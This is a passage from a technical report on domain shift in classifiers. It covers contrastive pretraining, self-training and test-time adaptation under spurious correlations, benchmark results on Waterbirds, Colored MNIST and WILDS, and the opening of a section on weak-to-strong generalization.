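An image classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a linear head, which predicts a label from those features. Contrastive pretraining trains the backbone without labels. It makes two copies of each image with random alterations called augmentations, such as cropping and flipping, and trains the backbone to give those copies similar features and other images different ones. Afterwards one trains the head on the labeled source data.

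The backbone keeps whatever the two copies have in common. Two crops of a photo of a cow on grass usually both show some cow and some grass, so the backbone can keep features of both the animal and the background.

*Connect, Not Collapse* (2022) explains why a head trained on source data can still work in the target domain. It assumes that augmentation is more likely to change only an image's class or only its domain than to change both at once. Under this assumption, and a standard random model of which images augmentation connects, pretraining learns separate features for class and domain.

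Garg and colleagues object that a strong spurious feature breaks the assumption. If no crop fully hides the background, a source cow on grass never looks like a source camel on sand, but it might look like a target camel on grass. Changing both class and domain is then easier than changing class alone.

### What pretraining does in the linear model

To analyze this case, Garg and colleagues pretrain a linear backbone Φ on a pool of half source and half target data. Their augmentation multiplies every coordinate by its own random number between 0 and 1, so it treats signal and spurious coordinates alike. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ as two copies of the same input, the backbone minimizes

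$$\mathbb E\,\|\Phi(a_1)-\Phi(a_2)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[\Phi(a)\Phi(a)^\top]=I .$$

The constraint stops the backbone from setting every feature to zero and keeps the features from duplicating each other. The solution consists of the features that correlate most strongly between copies. Theorem 5 says that only two of them involve the signal or spurious direction, and that each of these two mixes both. (It assumes that the signal is spread evenly over its coordinates.)

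This table applies their closed-form solution to the running example, which has 5 signal coordinates. The values are for a positive-class input.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between copies | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Signal part, both domains | 0.36 | 2.44 |
| Spurious part, source | 2.36 | −2.64 |
| Standard deviation of spurious part, target | 0.53 | 0.59 |

In the source domain, the two parts of feature 2 nearly cancel, so the feature hardly separates the classes. In the target domain, the spurious part is only noise, and feature 2 alone would classify more than 99.99% of examples correctly. But a head trained on source labels relies almost entirely on feature 1 and reaches a target accuracy of about 62%. This matches the pattern in Corollary 6, where the pretrained classifier beats ordinary source training but remains imperfect.

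Self-training then moves the head's weight from feature 1 to feature 2, because feature 2 puts the target examples into two well-separated groups. A numerical solution that keeps only these two features, as the proof does, ends with accuracy above 99.99%. Garg and colleagues also simulated this example and found near-perfect accuracy for pretraining combined with self-training and near-random accuracy for self-training alone.

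Theorem 7 guarantees high accuracy under certain conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier stops using the spurious feature entirely. In the numerical solution, the final classifier's weight on the spurious feature is still about one eleventh the size of its weight on the signal, with the opposite sign.

The required initial accuracy falls to 58% because pretraining rescales the data. In the raw inputs, each spurious coordinate has four times the mean square of the signal, which creates the trap described earlier. In the two pretrained features together, the signal has about ten times the mean square of the spurious part. The margin for error is still small. If initial accuracy is below 58%, self-training still finds the two groups in feature 2 but swaps their labels, so accuracy falls to nearly zero, not to 50% as it did on the raw inputs.

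### Noise that helps pretraining and hinders self-training

The closed-form solution also shows when pretraining helps. It multiplies the source-trained classifier's ratio of signal weight to spurious weight by

$$\frac{1+4\sigma_{sp}^2}{3\gamma^2+2\gamma^2/d_{in}+2\sigma_{in}^2(1-1/d_{in})},$$

where $d_{in}$ is the number of signal coordinates and $\sigma_{in}$ is their noise in directions other than the signal. (This formula follows from the solution in the paper but does not appear there.) In the running example, with $\sigma_{in}^2=0.05$, the factor is 5.4.

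The factor increases when the spurious coordinates are noisier in the target domain. Multiplying a coordinate by a random number changes it in proportion to its size, so noisier spurious coordinates differ more between copies, and pretraining gives them less weight.

The same noise hinders self-training from scratch. Garg and colleagues prove that self-training ends at 50% accuracy if σ_sp ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 1/(2√σ_sp). Theorem 5 covers large σ_sp, with γ shrinking in proportion to 1/σ_sp, so all its cases meet these conditions once the noise is large enough. Combining pretraining with self-training is therefore most useful where self-training alone falls to 50% accuracy.

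With little noise, pretraining can instead lower the initial accuracy. For γ = 1 and σ_sp = 0.5, with everything else as in the running example, the factor is 0.57, and pretraining would lower the initial accuracy from 67% to 60%, although self-training from scratch provably succeeds whenever γ ≥ σ_sp.

The theorems cover a narrow range. As σ_sp grows, the number of spurious coordinates can grow in proportion to σ_sp² while γ shrinks, and Corollary 6's bounds on accuracy then approach 50%. Theorem 7 also caps the number of spurious coordinates, which limits how large σ_sp can be. In the running example, the appendix's version of this cap is about 10, so the example's 20 coordinates violate it. The example's σ_sp = 1 is also too small for Corollary 6's approximation, so the corollary's lower bound would be 92%, while the actual accuracy is 62%.

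### Results on eight domain shifts

Garg and colleagues tested the combination on eight image datasets. In four (Living17, Nonliving26, Entity13 and Entity30), the classes contain different subgroups in the target than in the source. In the others, the shift is from older to newer satellite images (FMoW), from synthetic to real objects (VisDA), from product photographs to other visual styles (OfficeHome), or from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, a similar collection.

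Pretraining used SwAV, which assigns each copy of an image to a set of learned prototypes and predicts one copy's assignment from the other. The CIFAR-10 experiments instead used SimCLR, another contrastive method. Self-training used FixMatch, which trains on confident pseudo-labels and source labels together. All networks started from random weights. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Source only | Self-training | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
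|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Nonliving26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Entity13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Entity30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| OfficeHome | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Average | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

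Combining pretraining with self-training worked best on every dataset. It beat the better of the two methods alone by 1.8 to 8.1 points, a slightly wider range than the 3–8% in the paper's abstract. Pretraining's advantage over self-training comes mostly from VisDA and OfficeHome, and on the other six datasets the two methods differ by only about one point on average.

Adding self-training to pretraining helped much less when there was no domain shift. When all data came from one domain and 10% of the training data was labeled, it raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.1%. It removed about 4% of the errors that remained after pretraining, compared with about 14% under domain shift, so the higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the smaller gain.

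Including target images in pretraining also raised accuracy. When Garg and colleagues pretrained on source images alone, average accuracy was about 54% before self-training and 60% after it. When they pretrained on source and target images together, it was about 62% before and 68% after.

The linear model predicts only part of this. In the running example, pretraining on source data alone would give a better head, with about 73% accuracy. But feature 2 would then be uncorrelated between copies, so a backbone that keeps only the most strongly correlated features would drop it, leaving self-training with no better feature to switch to.

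### Better features or a better head?

A classifier can fail on target data because its features are poor or because its head uses good features badly. To separate these explanations, Garg and colleagues froze each trained backbone and fitted two new linear heads, called linear probes. The probe fitted with target labels measures the best target accuracy a linear head can reach with those features, and the probe fitted with source labels shows how close a head can get to that accuracy without target labels.

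Contrastive pretraining raised the accuracy of the target-label probe by about 14 points on average. Self-training barely changed that accuracy but substantially improved the accuracy of the source-label probe. Garg and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves the features, while self-training mainly improves how well a source-trained head transfers. The remaining gap between the two probes is also evidence that contrastive features do not transfer perfectly.

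This division of labor agrees with the linear model, but the mechanism can't be exactly the same. In the model, self-training changes only the head, so fitting a new head on source labels would undo it. In the experiments, a new head fitted on source labels did better after self-training than before, so self-training must have changed the backbone.

Updating the backbone during self-training can lower target accuracy. When Garg and colleagues let self-training update a nonlinear backbone on their simulated data, without augmentation, target accuracy fell more than 10 points below that of pretraining alone (more than 7 according to the appendix). They attribute the drop to overfitting, because a flexible network can memorize confident but wrong pseudo-labels from a finite sample.

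They then added the safeguards in FixMatch, and the combination beat pretraining by more than 20 points. The safeguards include augmentation, a confidence threshold, and training on source labels, so the result doesn't show how much augmentation contributed.

The eight datasets support the account of spurious features only indirectly. Synthetic and real objects differ in texture, lighting and background at once, and the subgroup datasets change the objects themselves. None of the datasets isolates a known spurious feature, so the gains could also come from features that are better in general. Measuring the weight on one known cue after pretraining, and again after self-training, would test the account more directly.

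### Larger pretrained backbones

Many current systems start from a backbone that someone else has pretrained on a very large collection of images. DINOv2, a prominent example, learns from several crops of each image by matching the output of a teacher network, which is a running average of the network being trained (Scardecchia, 2025, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*). Like contrastive pretraining, this encourages consistent outputs for different crops of the same image. But the pretraining images may not include the user's target domain, whose noise reduces the spurious weight in the linear model.

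*Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) suggests that target images matter less with a pretrained backbone such as DINOv2. Further pretraining of DINOv2 on microscope images made almost no difference to accuracy after fine-tuning on labeled data. *MC-PanDA++* (2026), which adapts models that label every region of a street scene, found that self-supervised pretraining makes models more robust to domain shift than supervised pretraining does. Neither result concerns a specific spurious feature.

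*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) uses datasets with misleading backgrounds, though without self-training. With one randomly chosen training image per class, DINOv2 scored 68% on Spawrious, while three other backbones scored between 32% and 46%. On Waterbirds, DINOv2 had the lowest score, 57%, and CLIP, which is pretrained to match images with text, had the highest, 72%. Scores vary widely between runs with so few training images, but these results give no reason to expect one backbone to be the most robust to every spurious background.

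A large backbone doesn't make self-training safe either. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (Kim, Hwang and Cho, 2026) reports that CLIP confidently misclassifies some corrupted images, and that entropy minimization reinforces these errors until the predictions collapse onto too few classes. The proposed method adds predictions from a frozen DINOv2 backbone, which doesn't share CLIP's bias toward text, and excludes unreliable examples from training. It beat the other CLIP-based methods in the paper's comparison on three sets of corrupted images.

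*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train? (2025)* found a similar collapse in a language model trained on its own majority answers to mathematics problems, with no domain shift involved. Training was much more stable, with comparable performance, when the pseudo-labels came from a fixed earlier version of the model. Fixed labels prevent new errors from feeding back into training, but they keep any errors the earlier version made.

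## What do experiments on spurious-correlation benchmarks show?

Testing the theory requires a dataset with a known spurious feature. Chen and colleagues built three such datasets. Newer work, which mostly adapts models while they are in use, relies on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. Self-training helped on some of these datasets and did serious harm on others.

### Colored digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues gave each image two color channels by multiplying its brightness by a number *w* in one channel and by 1 − *w* in the other, so *w* sets the color. In their ten-class version, each digit has its own tenth of the range of *w* from 0 to 1, so a 3 has the values from 0.3 to 0.4. With probability *p*, a source image gets a color from its digit's own range, and otherwise it gets a random color from the whole range. In the target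 domain, every color is equally likely for every digit.

Entropy minimization raised target accuracy from 82% to 91% at *p* = 0.95 but lowered it from 72% to 67% at *p* = 0.97. This small change in *p* matters because using color increases a classifier's training loss only on images with the wrong color for their digit. By construction, the 20,000 source training images include about 900 such images at *p* = 0.95 and about 540 at *p* = 0.97.

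The failure is hard to predict from source accuracy. At *p* = 0.97, the classifier was right on 98% of source test images, and a classifier using only color would be right on 97.3%. On target images, using only color would give 10% accuracy, so a classifier with 72% accuracy there still relied heavily on shape.

Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that self-training needs a decently accurate initial classifier, but their experiment can't separate the effect of initial accuracy from that of reliance on color, because raising *p* lowers accuracy and increases that reliance. Separating them would require initial classifiers with equal accuracy but different reliance on color. The run at *p* = 0.97 also lasted only 50 epochs, compared with 300 at *p* = 0.95, so its accuracy might not have settled at 67%. If initial accuracy is what matters, the threshold on this dataset is between 72% and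 82%. Theorem 3.2 requires more than 99%, though it covers only two Gaussian classes.

The two-class version, which separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, is closer to the setting of the theorems. In 90% of source images, the color value falls on the side of 0.5 assigned to the image's class. Entropy minimization raised target accuracy from 94% to 96%.

Here the spurious feature is Gaussian and independent of the label in the target, as the theory assumes, but it isn't a separate input, because color multiplies the brightness of the digit. The initial accuracy of 94% is below what Theorem 3.2 requires, so self-training's success is further evidence that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. Chen and colleagues don't report a value for the margin, but they plot the network's outputs for images with a neutral color, and more of these outputs lie far from zero after self-training.

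Of the 10,000 test images, 9,251 changed in the way the theory predicts. This pattern holds for 78% of the 349 images that self-training corrected and 52% of the 86 that became misclassified, compared with 93% of the rest. Most of the agreement therefore comes from images where self-training did not affect accuracy. Even so, the images that fit the pattern account for 226 of the net gain of 263 correct predictions, so the mechanism can explain most of the improvement.

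### Hair color and gender

The CelebA experiment uses real photographs, with 1,250 blond men and 1,749 non-blond women in the source data and about 57,000 unlabeled photographs in the target data. The source-trained classifier reached 94% accuracy on the source data and 81% on the target data, and self-training raised the target accuracy to 88%.

A classifier that followed only the source rule (blond means man) would misclassify every blond woman and every non-blond man. The initial accuracy of 81% therefore shows that this classifier already relied largely on other features. Chen and colleagues print a random sample of the photographs that the classifier got right only after self-training. Most show blond women, non-blond men, or people with hats or unusual hairstyles, which suggests that the classifier came to rely less on the source rule.

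Unlike the theory, the experiment keeps CelebA's natural correlation in the target data and includes the labeled source data in the loss. The natural correlation makes average accuracy hard to interpret. A classifier that had learned the opposite rule, that blond means woman, would also score well on blond women. It would fail on blond men, but they are too rare in the target data to change the average much. Accuracy on each of the four groups would show whether the classifier had learned this rule, but the paper reports only averages. It also doesn't measure the margin.

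### Entropy minimization at test time

Test-time adaptation is self-training on the examples a model receives while it is in use. The model makes predictions on each small batch, then takes a small training step on it. It has no access to the source data and uses each example only once. Tent, the usual baseline, minimizes the entropy of the predictions by adjusting only the network's normalization layers, which rescale the values passed between layers.

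*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tests Tent and several successors on two datasets with strong spurious correlations. In the Waterbirds source data, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. In the standard test set, half of each kind appear on land and half on water, so background is independent of the label in the target, as the theory assumes. However, background takes two values instead of following a Gaussian.

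Colored MNIST here is a different dataset from the colored digits above. It has two classes and two colors. The color does not match the class in 20% of the source images and 90% of the target images, so the correlation is reversed in the target, as in the CelebA experiment.

The table shows average and worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Colored MNIST, average | Colored MNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
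|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tent | 57.1 | 9.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| MEMO | 63.8 | 6.2 | 82.3 | 50.5 |
| SENTRY | 63.2 | 15.8 | 85.8 | 60.9 |
| EATA | 60.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 | 52.4 |
| SAR | 58.4 | 12.4 | 82.6 | 53.4 |
| DeYO | 78.2 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 73.9 |

Every method except DeYO, the paper's own, lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. On Waterbirds, Tent lowered it by almost 11 points but left average accuracy nearly unchanged, so accuracy on other groups must have risen. Greater reliance on the background would have this effect. In the earlier example, using the background to classify blurred animals lowered accuracy on the groups with a misleading background, and it would leave the average unchanged if backgrounds were evenly mixed. On Waterbirds, the model might use the background in the same way for small or partly hidden birds, although the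 paper doesn't test this.

Tent also replaces the normalization statistics from training with those of the current batch. Some of the change may come from this step rather than from minimizing entropy, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

Tent does very well on other kinds of shift. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions, it raised average accuracy from 18.0% to 43.1%. The starting model was far less accurate there than on Waterbirds, though ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes and random guessing would give 0.1%. Initial accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether Tent helps, since it can harm the worst group even when initial accuracy is 83%. It also matters whether the errors follow a feature that self-training can strengthen.

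On Colored MNIST, the errors were very unevenly distributed. If the two classes are equally common, the images with a misleading color form two groups, each with 45% of the test data. The unadapted model was right on 20% of one group, so it must have been right on nearly all of the other to reach 63% accuracy overall. A classifier that relied on color alone would have failed on both groups. This model may instead have used color to classify images of one color and shape to classify images of the other. A linear classifier with symmetric features, as in the cow and camel examples, can't do that. The theory's conditions on initial accuracy and margin therefore don't apply directly, and the paper doesn't measure the margin.

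### Why confident predictions can be the wrong ones to trust

EATA and SAR apply a confidence threshold by training only on low-entropy examples. Lee, Jung and colleagues divided by entropy the images in the worst group in Waterbirds, and found the lowest accuracy in the most confident quarter.

This fits the earlier point that a strong spurious feature can make a model confident in its mistakes. Heat maps of the image regions behind some very confident predictions also fit, since they highlight the bird when the prediction is correct and more of the background when it is wrong.

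The result applies only to the worst group. Confident predictions may still be more accurate than others across the whole test set, and without labels a user can't tell which images belong to the worst group. A method that keeps confident predictions can therefore improve the average accuracy of its pseudo-labels while training on the worst mistakes in a minority group.

Lee, Jung and colleagues also offer an argument for linear classifiers. An entropy-minimization step on an example adds a positive multiple of $\hat y\,v(x)$ to the weights, where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label and $v(x)$ lists the features. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the average features of the two classes in the target domain. The step then changes the gap between the average scores of the classes in proportion to

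$$\hat y\,v(x)^\top(m_+-m_-).$$

They call an example harmful if this quantity is negative, because training on it moves the classes closer together. If color is reversed in the target, the color component of $m_+-m_-$ opposes the source rule. A confident example with a strong color can then be harmful even if its pseudo-label is correct, because training on it increases the weight on a cue that usually predicts the wrong class in the target.

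The argument fits Colored MNIST better than Waterbirds. When the background is independent of the label, both classes have the same average background, so the background contributes nothing to $m_+-m_-$. Increasing its weight then doesn't change the gap between the classes, so it isn't harm under the definition. But it makes the scores within each class more variable, which lowers accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the definition includes the signal's contribution μ but omits the spurious feature's contribution σ.

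### Testing whether a prediction depends on shape

DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", adds a second test to the one for low entropy. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Predict the class and record its probability.
2. Cut the image into patches, shuffle them, and run the model again. This destroys the object's shape but preserves local colors and textures.
3. Calculate how far the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen. A large drop means that the prediction depended on shape.
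4. Train on the image only if its entropy is below one threshold and the drop is above another. Images with lower entropy and larger drops get more weight.

We can apply the idea to the earlier example in which the background has a weight of 1, a clear cow's shape contributes 2 to the score, and a blurred cow's shape contributes 0.2. Suppose that shuffling removes the shape's contribution entirely and leaves the background's intact. (These numbers are a calculation for illustration and don't come from the paper.)

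| Photograph | Confidence | Drop in probability | Change in background weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cow on grass | 95% | 0.22 | +0.05 |
| Clear cow on sand | 73% | 0.46 | −0.37 |
| Blurred cow on grass | 77% | 0.04 | +0.30 |
| Blurred cow on sand | 69% | −0.04 | +0.45 |

Training on all four photographs raises the background weight, as calculated earlier. Training only on those with a drop above 0.1 excludes both blurred photographs and lowers the weight by 0.32. No confidence threshold can make this selection, because any threshold that excludes both blurred photographs also excludes the clear photograph of a cow on sand.

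DeYO applies both tests, however, so a strict entropy threshold could still discard the clear cow on sand. The probability-drop test also can't correct every classifier that starts out relying too much on the background. With weights of 0.6 on shape and 0.8 on background, the classifier labels clear cows on sand as camels. Shuffling makes it more certain of "camel", so DeYO rejects these photographs. The remaining photographs, cows on grass and camels on sand, increase both weights equally. The ratio between the weights therefore approaches 1 but never passes it, so the background stops gaining influence relative to the shape, but the shape doesn't become the stronger feature.

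The largest gain was in worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST, which rose from 20.1% to 67.4%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.9% to 73.9%. The paper's text overstates the lead in average accuracy. It reports improvements over the second-best results of 17.43 points on Colored MNIST and 4.47 on Waterbirds, but those are the leads over EATA and Tent. MEMO was second on Colored MNIST and SENTRY on Waterbirds, so the actual leads were about 14.5 and 1.7 points.

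DeYO's advantage comes from information that the unlabeled data don't contain. It is built on the assumption that shape is the reliable feature, which is true by construction in the bird and digit benchmarks. That assumption breaks the tie described earlier between the signal and a two-valued feature. If the label depends on texture or color instead, as it might in tissue images, DeYO's test could reject the most useful examples.

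Users must also set the method's two thresholds, normally without target labels. Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found that such settings strongly affect the results of test-time adaptation. Strategies for choosing them without labels worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but only those with some supervision, such as a few labeled test examples, worked consistently. A user who has to guess the thresholds may therefore get smaller gains than the table shows.

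### Results since 2024

Newer work shows the same main pattern. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that Tent raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 81.8% to 83.6% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 55.0%. DeYO reached 72.0% on the worst group, and the paper's own method, DualTTA, reached 72.5%. On Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 20.1% without adaptation, 9.0% with Tent, 65.6% with DeYO and 68.8% with DualTTA. On both benchmarks, DualTTA's gain over DeYO is small compared with DeYO's gain over Tent, which uses plain entropy minimization.

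Shamsi and colleagues also tested their method on these datasets. It adapts several copies of a model and encourages them to differ. Their best version penalizes copies that react to input changes in the same way.

| Average target accuracy | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| DeYO | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Several copies, not pushed apart | 79.2% | 87.9% |
| Several copies, pushed apart | 81.3% | 89.2% |

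About half of the improvement over DeYO came from having several copies of the model. The method also selects examples with DeYO's shape test, so its results don't show that diversity alone is enough to find the right feature. Shamsi and colleagues give no worst-group accuracy for these datasets and no result for the unadapted model. The average accuracies are encouraging, but average accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls, as it did with Tent on Waterbirds.

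Other comparisons suggest that a method's success on one kind of shift does not reliably predict its success on another. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared nine algorithms over a range of shifts and concluded that none could handle all the common types. Lee, Jung and colleagues cite that study to support the claim that conventional methods fail under strong spurious correlations.

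*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) similarly found that methods that update normalization layers, including DeYO and SAR, were among the strongest on corrupted images but less competitive on natural shifts and on tasks with very similar classes. A good result on ImageNet-C, which consists of corrupted images, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well when the background is a spurious feature.

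### Unlabeled data in WILDS

Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are artificial, whereas the shifts in the WILDS datasets arise from real use, such as a new hospital, a new camera location or a later year. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabeled data to eight of these datasets and compared several ways of using it. The results are five years old, but they cover a wider range of realistic shifts than the test-time experiments.

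Three of the methods are forms of self-training. Pseudo-Label (Lee, 2013) and FixMatch, which Garg and colleagues also used, relabel each batch during training. FixMatch also adds altered copies of each image. Noisy Student first trains a teacher on the labeled data until it converges, then trains a student on the teacher's labels with altered images. It updates the labels only a few times.

The table gives results on the test domains. A dash means that there is no result for that method.

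| Dataset and measure | Source only | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animals at new camera locations (macro F1) | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| FMoW, land use in later satellite images (worst-region accuracy) | 34.8 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| Camelyon17, tumors at a new hospital (accuracy) | 82.0 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| PovertyMap, wealth in new countries (worst-group correlation) | 0.49 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 |
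| GlobalWheat, wheat heads in new fields (accuracy) | 50.5 | 42.7 | – | 49.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, properties of new molecules (average precision) | 28.3 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (worst-group accuracy) | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | – |
| Amazon, reviews by new users (10th-percentile accuracy) | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | – |

Sagawa and colleagues tested Pseudo-Label on seven datasets, and it scored below source-only training on six of them. FixMatch scored below source-only training on all four datasets where they tested it, while Noisy Student clearly improved on source-only training on two of six. Faulty code is unlikely to explain these results, because all three methods beat source-only training on an older benchmark that shifts from photographs to sketches. FixMatch also beat source-only training on all eight datasets in a study by Garg and colleagues.

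Some of the WILDS differences are uncertain. On Camelyon17, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for source-only training and 8.2 for Pseudo-Label. Randomly altering the training images, including changing their colors to imitate the different stains hospitals use, raised source-only accuracy there from 70.8% to 82.0% without unlabeled data, a larger gain than Noisy Student added afterwards.

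Sagawa and colleagues suggest that continually updating pseudo-labels might hurt. FixMatch does this from the start of training, before the model has learned much from the source labels, so its first pseudo-labels may be much less accurate than the source-only model's predictions. Noisy Student generates pseudo-labels only after its teacher is fully trained. The suggestion that continual updates might hurt conflicts with Chen and colleagues' advice to relabel often, unless frequent relabeling can speed up harm as well as improvement, as suggested earlier. On Camelyon17, frequent relabeling may have reinforced errors. FixMatch and Noisy Student also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

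The theory's conditions are mostly unknown for these datasets. The source-only results give the initial accuracy only for methods that start from a trained classifier. None of the experiments measures a margin or identifies a single spurious feature, so we can't tell whether such a feature is Gaussian, has two values or still predicts the label in the target. On iWildCam, the scenery at each camera is a plausible spurious feature, as in the camera-trap study described at the start. But the unlabeled images came from cameras outside the target locations, so self-training couldn't adapt to the target scenery directly.

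CivilComments comes closest of the eight to testing a known spurious cue. The task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups are defined by the label and mentions of demographic identities. A classifier can learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity and then misclassify harmless comments that mention one.

Pseudo-Label left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 66.9% compared with 66.6%. The standard deviations between runs were 2.6 and 1.6 points, so the experiment detected neither a benefit nor any harm. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with the true labels of the additional comments, worst-group accuracy rose only to 69.4%, and pseudo-labels for the same comments were unlikely to do better.

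The unlabeled comments may also contain the correlation between identity and toxicity. They come from the same collection as the labeled ones, and Sagawa and colleagues don't report how strong the correlation is among them. If it persists, the earlier calculation predicts that the classifier will still rely somewhat on the cue even when self-training works as intended. FixMatch and Noisy Student might have behaved differently, but they need altered copies of each input, and the study used none for text.

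### Comparing the outcomes with the theory

Plain entropy minimization did best when color varied smoothly in the target and the starting classifier was at least 82% accurate. It reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature has two values. This is consistent with the argument that a two-valued feature can form clusters as distinct as those of the signal.

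The agreement is suggestive, but the experiments differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues trained on the target data for up to 300 epochs and reported average accuracy. Tent adjusts only the normalization layers in a single pass, and the accuracy loss it causes on Waterbirds appears almost entirely in the worst group. Accuracy on the colored digits might also have fallen for particular combinations of digit and color, but the average would hide this.

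A reversed correlation didn't guarantee success either. The reversal may have helped on CelebA, where the classifier started at 81% accuracy and the loss still included source labels. On Colored MNIST, color indicated the wrong label in 90% of target images, but Tent doesn't use the true labels, so its loss doesn't directly measure this. The classifier started at 63% accuracy, and Tent made it worse.

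The table gives results for datasets with a known or likely spurious cue. Figures are accuracies in percent, and where there are two, the second is worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Spurious feature and label in the target | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, ten classes, *p* = 0.95 | Independent, uniform color | Entropy minimization | 82 | 91 |
| Colored digits, ten classes, *p* = 0.97 | Independent, uniform color | Entropy minimization | 72 | 67 |
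| Colored digits, two classes | Independent, Gaussian color | Entropy minimization | 94 | 96 |
| CelebA | Reversed, natural correlation | Entropy minimization with source labels | 81 | 88 |
| Waterbirds | Independent, two backgrounds | Tent | 83.2 / 64.9 | 83.0 / 54.1 |
| Waterbirds | Independent, two backgrounds | DeYO | 83.2 / 64.9 | 87.4 / 73.9 |
| Colored MNIST | Reversed, two colors | Tent | 63.4 / 20.1 | 57.1 / 9.8 |
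| Colored MNIST | Reversed, two colors | DeYO | 63.4 / 20.1 | 78.2 / 67.4 |
| CivilComments (worst group only) | Not measured | Pseudo-Label | 66.6 | 66.9 |

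## What happens when a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels?

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions, so it has every feature it needs to repeat its mistakes. Weak-to-strong training uses two models. A weaker teacher trains on labeled data and then assigns pseudo-labels to unlabeled data, and a stronger pretrained student trains on those pseudo-labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher.

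*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) introduced the setup to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It measured the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels, and how much of that gap a student trained on the teacher's pseudo-labels recovered. On 22 language classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

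A stronger student also outperformed its weaker teacher on images. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the student was a linear head on features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so training on AlexNet's labels closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the student trained on true labels.

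### When does the student copy the teacher's mistakes?

Suppose a teacher correctly labels every animal on its usual background but only 30% of those on the unusual one. If the unlabeled photographs contain equal numbers of both, 65% of its labels are right. Suppose also that its mistakes follow no pattern except the background. A student that represents only shape finds the label "cow" on 65% of the cows, so it learns to classify every animal correctly. A student that represents both shape and background finds that most cows on sand have the label "camel". It learns to sort by background and reaches 50%, which is worse than its teacher. (These numbers are invented.)

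A stronger student is therefore safer only if it has a feature that predicts the true label, and it helps if the student can't easily represent the pattern in the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested the second point with linear classifiers on features from a language model. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student barely improved on the teacher. When they instead flipped true labels at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels, because random mistakes average out.

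They also built a spurious pattern into language tasks by flipping the labels of the longest prompts. The student learned these mistakes much faster than those of a real weak model. In a more extreme test, every prompt included an added sentence that revealed the teacher's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. These tests measure how readily a language model copies a known pattern of mistakes, but the patterns were artificial.

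With real weak teachers, students often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student too long on weak labels, based on theoretical error bounds.

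### A model with core and group features

Liu and colleagues analyze how spurious correlations affect the student's gain over its teacher. Their theory concerns regression, where the label is a number. The label depends only on $d$ core features, which correspond to the signal features in this report, and random noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$. A few group features indicate whether an example belongs to the majority or the minority. In the cow and camel example, the group depends on whether the background is typical for the animal, so cows on sand and camels on grass are both in the minority.

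Both models can use the core features and also products of core and group features, which carry the spurious correlation. For example, if the animal is coded as +1 for cow and −1 for camel, and typicality as +1 or −1, their product equals the background. The teacher has $p_T-1$ group features and the student has $p_S-1$, with $p_S\le p_T$. The student is the stronger model here because it entangles the core features with fewer group features.

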